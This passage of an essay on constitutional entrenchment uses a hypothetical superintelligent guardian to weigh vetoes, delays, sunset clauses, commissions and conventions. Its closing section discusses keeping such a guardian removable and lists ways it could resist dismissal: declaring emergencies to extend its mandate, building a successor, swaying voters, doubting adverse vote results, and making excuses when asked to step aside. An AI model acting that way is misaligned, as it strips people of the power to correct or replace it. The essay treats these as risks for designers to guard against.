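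Suppose that a legislature considers 100 proposals, of which 10 would violate rights. It passes 2 of those 10 and all 90 others. A guardian then reviews the 92 new laws. It stops 90% of the violations but wrongly blocks 5% of the acceptable laws. On average, it prevents 1.8 violations and blocks 4.5 acceptable laws.

The number of mistakes rises from 2 to 4.7, since 0.2 violations still get through and 4.5 acceptable laws are lost. Because the guardian prevents 1.8 violations, it is worthwhile only if one violation is worse than losing 2.5 acceptable laws (4.5 divided by 1.8). Many people would accept that if the violations were serious and the lost laws were fairly ordinary.

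The figure depends heavily on how good the legislature is. If the legislature passed all 10 violations, the guardian would prevent 9 of them and still block 4.5 acceptable laws, so a violation would only have to be half as bad as the loss of one acceptable law. If the legislature passed just 1, the figure would be 5. A more accurate guardian would also lower the figure. If the guardian wrongly blocked only 1% of acceptable laws, the original figure of 2.5 would fall to 0.5.

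Fallon calls his case "uneasy" because it relies on premises that he does not try to prove. One is that courts have a distinctive perspective and so notice some violations that legislators miss. Without this premise, there would be no obvious reason to stop at two vetoes rather than add more. A guardian would very probably notice things that legislators miss.

Another premise is that passing a law is more likely to violate rights than failing to pass one. Fallon admits that this depends on how unjust the existing arrangements are. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the federal territories, so the Court's veto protected slaveholders. A guardian's veto could do similar damage if the successors tried to correct an injustice that the adopters had overlooked.

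The argument also requires that one side of the dispute has no comparable right at stake. If a law against hate speech protects minorities but restricts speakers, blocking it protects one right at the expense of another, so a mistaken ruling either way could violate a right. Fallon tentatively suggests that courts first ask whether a case could reasonably be seen as a conflict between fundamental rights. If so, they should either leave the matter to the legislature or let the legislature override their ruling.

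The dispute about jealousy seems to be a case of this kind. Some successors believe that permitting such births wrongs the children, and others believe that forbidding them wrongs the parents. A guardian that followed Fallon's suggestion would let the successors' decision stand. His argument therefore supports a veto for the core of the rights clause but not for the contested-values clause.

### When blocks are permanent and laws are not

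Under the charter, a mistaken block is permanent, whereas later legislators can repeal a bad law. The calculation so far does not include this difference. Suppose that a law which violates rights lasts 10 years before repeal, and that an acceptable law would have been useful for 100 years. A permanent veto then prevents 18 years of violations (1.8 laws times 10 years) but also prevents 450 years of useful law (4.5 laws times 100 years). The veto does more good than harm only if a year of violation is worse than losing 25 years of a useful law.

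Suppose a supermajority notices each mistaken block and lifts it after 20 years, but leaves the correct blocks in place. Or suppose the guardian can delay laws for two years but not block them, after which the legislature drops half of the delayed violations and passes everything else.

| Form of override | Years of violation prevented | Years of useful law lost | How many times worse a year of violation must be |
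|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent veto | 18 | 450 | 25 |
| Veto that a supermajority lifts after 20 years | 18 | 90 | 5 |
| Two-year delay | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Delay is the easiest of these to justify, but it allows more violations. On these figures, the supermajority veto does better than delay if a year of violation is more than 9 times as bad as a year without a useful law. The permanent veto never does better than the supermajority veto, since it prevents the same violations but leads to more years without useful laws.

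A defender of the charter could object that supermajorities sometimes do terrible things. Suppose they lift one correct block in ten. The permanent veto would then prevent another 1.8 years of violations but block another 360 years of useful law, so it would be worthwhile only if a year of violation were at least 200 times as bad as losing a year of useful law. That may well be true of slavery, but surely not of every dispute about the voting age.

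Repeal also does not help people the state has already killed, and slaves cannot vote for it. If violations lasted for a century too, the table's figure for the permanent veto would fall from 25 back to 2.5. The calculation therefore supports the strongest protection where a violation would be grave and hard to reverse, and much weaker protection elsewhere.

These numbers do not show who should decide what counts as a violation. Fallon concedes that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as one, and about how much each kind of mistake matters. That disagreement hardly matters for slavery, because nobody who takes rights seriously would consider a law allowing it acceptable, but in the case of jealousy the successors would disagree about which column of the table the guardian's refusal belonged in.

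Fallon also argues that good results contribute to legitimacy. He treats democratic procedures as one source of legitimacy among several, and thinks an undemocratic veto can make a system of government more legitimate overall if it reduces violations of rights. He doubts that good results could legitimize a hereditary dictatorship that protected every right except political ones. His defence of courts assumes a working legislature that makes most of the important decisions.

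Fallon adds that an earlier vote gives an entrenched rule some democratic standing if later citizens see the earlier voters as partners in a shared project. He notes that Americans accept laws that Congress passed in 1789 but would not accept being bound by a vote of the British Parliament. The successors who tried to dismiss the guardian may have come to see its adopters more as Americans see the British Parliament. Even for courts, Fallon recommends only mild entrenchment in a healthy society, though he allows for more if the society is in danger of deteriorating. He suggests that a rule that a supermajority can change is less troubling than one that cannot be changed at all.

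### Whether delay is enough

Waldron thinks a fear of panic cannot justify even mild entrenchment. As Kis reports, Waldron thinks a delaying procedure would be enough and would leave majority rule intact.

Blackman (2013), in *I agree with Jefferson on Waiting Period for Laws*, compares a waiting period for laws to the cooling-off period that some buyers must observe before they can collect a gun. No legislature could vote on a bill until a set number of months had passed. In an emergency it could act at once, but the law would lapse after a set number of days unless a supermajority kept renewing it. Norway uses a longer delay for constitutional amendments. According to *Whose Constitution?*, one parliament must receive the proposal and a later one, chosen at a general election in between, must approve it by two-thirds. Voters can therefore replace the people who first considered it.

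Delay would work in the epidemic case if fear of the disease faded within a year or two. Other decisions, like the one about the asteroid, cannot wait and would need an emergency exception. That exception would be dangerous in the epidemic, because the frightened majority would certainly call its forced-labour law an emergency measure. The exception would therefore have to exclude killing, enslavement and disenfranchisement.

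Waldron's proposal works less well against lasting hatred. White majorities in the American South denied black citizens the vote for generations, and a two-year delay would have changed very little. Waldron could reply that such a society doesn't meet his assumption that people respect rights, so he never claimed delay would be enough for it. But the writers of a constitution cannot know which kind of society will inherit it. Fallon makes this point when he says that a healthy society may take precautions against becoming an unhealthy one.

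A two-year delay would clearly have been enough for the vote on jealousy. The successors had already argued for thirty years, and the delay would have given them a chance to confirm their vote.

### Clauses that grow

A guardian could also keep its veto but change how it interprets the charter as the successors change their own interpretation. The legal philosopher Wil Waluchow defends reading constitutions this way, comparing them to a living tree. The metaphor comes from a 1929 judgment that women were "persons" who could sit in Canada's Senate.

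The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why drafters might want such growth. The drafters of the United States Constitution's Eighth Amendment could have banned specific punishments, such as drawing and quartering, but they banned "cruel and unusual punishments" instead. Abstract words let drafters agree on a principle when they disagree about particular cases, and let later people apply that principle to situations the drafters could not foresee. If later people conclude that a punishment the drafters accepted is cruel, they can ban it without changing the text.

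On this approach, the guardian could ask what "redesign of human nature" ought to mean in year 120, rather than what the adopters would have called one. It might decide that removing jealousy was closer to treating an illness. Likewise, "anyone" in the rights clause could come to include beings the adopters had ignored.

Critics reply that judges who can update a constitution are writing a new one, although nobody elected them to do so. Waluchow and the American scholar David Strauss answer that judges develop abstract rights case by case, much as they have developed common law ideas such as negligence. Each judge must take account of earlier decisions, so none can simply impose personal opinions.

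This discipline would be much weaker for a guardian. A human court's precedents come from many judges, and each new judge has grown up in a more recent society. The guardian would write all its own precedents and answer to no colleagues or successors. If it updated the charter by its own moral views, it would rule people who never chose those views, and if it refused to update anything, the adopters would still be ruling them.

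A better arrangement would let living people decide what the abstract clauses mean and have the guardian enforce their answer. A court or a large citizens' assembly, with members who changed regularly, could rule on whether removing jealousy, for example, was a redesign of human nature. But a hostile majority might fill the court with people who thought that "anyone" did not include the infected, so the core of the rights clause would need more precise wording than the rest.

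González-Ricoy also argues that although abstract wording helps a constitution fit new circumstances, it does not mean that later generations have agreed to the constitution, and it gives them little more power to change it. For that, they need a regular chance to revise the text itself.

### Expiry, commissions and conventions

Jefferson's proposal that constitutions should lapse after 19 years would let later generations decide for themselves. Lawmakers can apply the same idea to a single rule with a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. For instance, a country might limit its carbon emissions for 30 years and let the next generation decide whether to continue.

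González-Ricoy objects to compulsory expiry because rules meant to protect later people often need to last. Companies will hesitate to invest in cleaner technology if a pollution limit may soon disappear. He also thinks compulsory expiry can reduce people's freedom, because it forces them to replace a constitution they like at a time they did not choose. And a debate that starts because a date has arrived may attract less interest than one that starts because people want a change.

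These objections are stronger against letting the protections lapse than against letting the guardian's mandate lapse. The ban on slavery could remain law while later generations decided every 20 years or so whether a superintelligence should keep enforcing it. The guardian could continue for a short fixed period after losing a vote, so that a replacement could take over without the dangerous gap that worried Madison.

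In *Whose Constitution?*, the political scientist Jörg Tremmel rejects both automatic expiry and permanent rules, and proposes that a commission review the constitution about every 25 years. Unlike a constitutional convention, which can write a whole new document, the commission would only suggest changes to particular clauses, and the old text would stay in force if people rejected them. He based the interval on how long it takes for new voters to become as numerous as the surviving voters who adopted the constitution. Under the charter, four commissions would have met before the vote on jealousy.

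The commission's proposals would have to pass under the country's ordinary rules for amendment. That is sensible where the rules are reasonable, as in Norway, whose constitution has changed about 200 times since 1814. But the charter has no rules for amendment, so even excellent proposals from a commission would have no effect.

Tremmel also accepts that a country might put some questions beyond amendment for a limited time. Qatar's constitution barred amendments for its first ten years. Portugal's normally allows a revision only once five years have passed since the last one, but four-fifths of the members of parliament can start one sooner. The adopters could have protected the guardian in the same way during its first years, when people were still learning how it behaved.

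He adds a practical argument for flexibility. Research on national constitutions suggests that those that are easier to amend tend to last longer, so founders who want their work to survive have a reason to let others revise it. A guardian could keep an unpopular charter in place indefinitely, so its founders would lose this practical reason and have only the moral one.

Fourteen American states ask their voters at fixed intervals whether to call a constitutional convention. Eight ask every 20 years, one every 16, four every 10 and one every 9. According to a 1970 study that Tremmel cites, states with such rules had held 72 of these votes, and voters had said yes in 29 of them. Only 21 conventions followed. Even without a superintelligence, state governments or legislatures blocked the other eight, more than a quarter of those that voters had approved.

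González-Ricoy prefers conventions that must meet at least once in each person's lifetime, whether or not a government wants them. He accepts them only under demanding conditions:

- Ordinary citizens, and not members of parliament, draft the proposals.
- The state chooses these citizens by lot, with some seats reserved for minorities, or by proportional election.
- They receive legal and technical advice.
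- The public has time to deliberate, perhaps including a paid national holiday for the purpose.
- A referendum with a minimum turnout decides whether to accept the proposals.

If the proposals fail, the existing constitution continues. He thinks later people could not then complain that the founders had imposed their will, because they would have had a real chance to change the constitution. This may be too generous when the change needs a large majority. Suppose 60% of the successors want to dismiss the guardian but the rules require two-thirds. They have had their chance, but they still live under a power most of them reject. For the guardian's mandate, unlike the ban on slavery, requiring a majority for renewal would be fairer than requiring a supermajority for dismissal.

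### What the guardian would have to accept

All of these procedures work only if whoever loses a vote accepts the result. When the loser is a superintelligence, its makers have to design it to accept the result.

An expiry date is the form of override that relies least on the guardian's judgement. The guardian and every copy of it must stop on a set date unless it has received a valid renewal, so nobody has to win a vote to remove it. Its designers would have to make sure that it did not extend its mandate by declaring an emergency or build another system to carry on its work. Later generations would also need police, courts and other defences that could work without the guardian, or they would have no real choice but to renew it.

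Removal by supermajority requires a vote count that the guardian does not control. Under a two-thirds rule, the guardian could stay in power by persuading just over a third of voters, so people would have to limit what it could say and do during the campaign, as many countries limit what civil servants may do during an election. A unanimity rule, which English law applies to beneficiaries who want to end a trust, would let a single supporter keep the guardian in power.

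Under a commission, the guardian would have to obey amendments to its instructions, including any it thought unwise. Under a convention, it might also have to accept an entirely new charter. The guardian should have no part in choosing the members or setting the agenda of either body, and it should not be their only source of advice. If the guardian had a veto that the legislature could override, or a power to delay laws, its duty would be simpler but would arise much more often. It would have to let a law take effect after a proper vote, even if it was sure that the law was a mistake.

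Somebody also has to decide whether a vote was proper. A dictator could easily switch off a guardian that obeyed anyone who announced a result. If the guardian instead investigated every result itself, it could always find a reason to doubt one that went against it. The charter could name several independent bodies in different countries and require the guardian to accept any result that most of them had certified. Those bodies could be corrupt, but the successors could replace their members.

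Even if the override rule is precise, people can't be sure the guardian will follow it until they have seen it do so. The successors could require it to hand over its duties for a month every few years and resume them only with their permission. If it made excuses, or if essential services failed whenever it stepped back, they would learn early that they had little real power to dismiss it.
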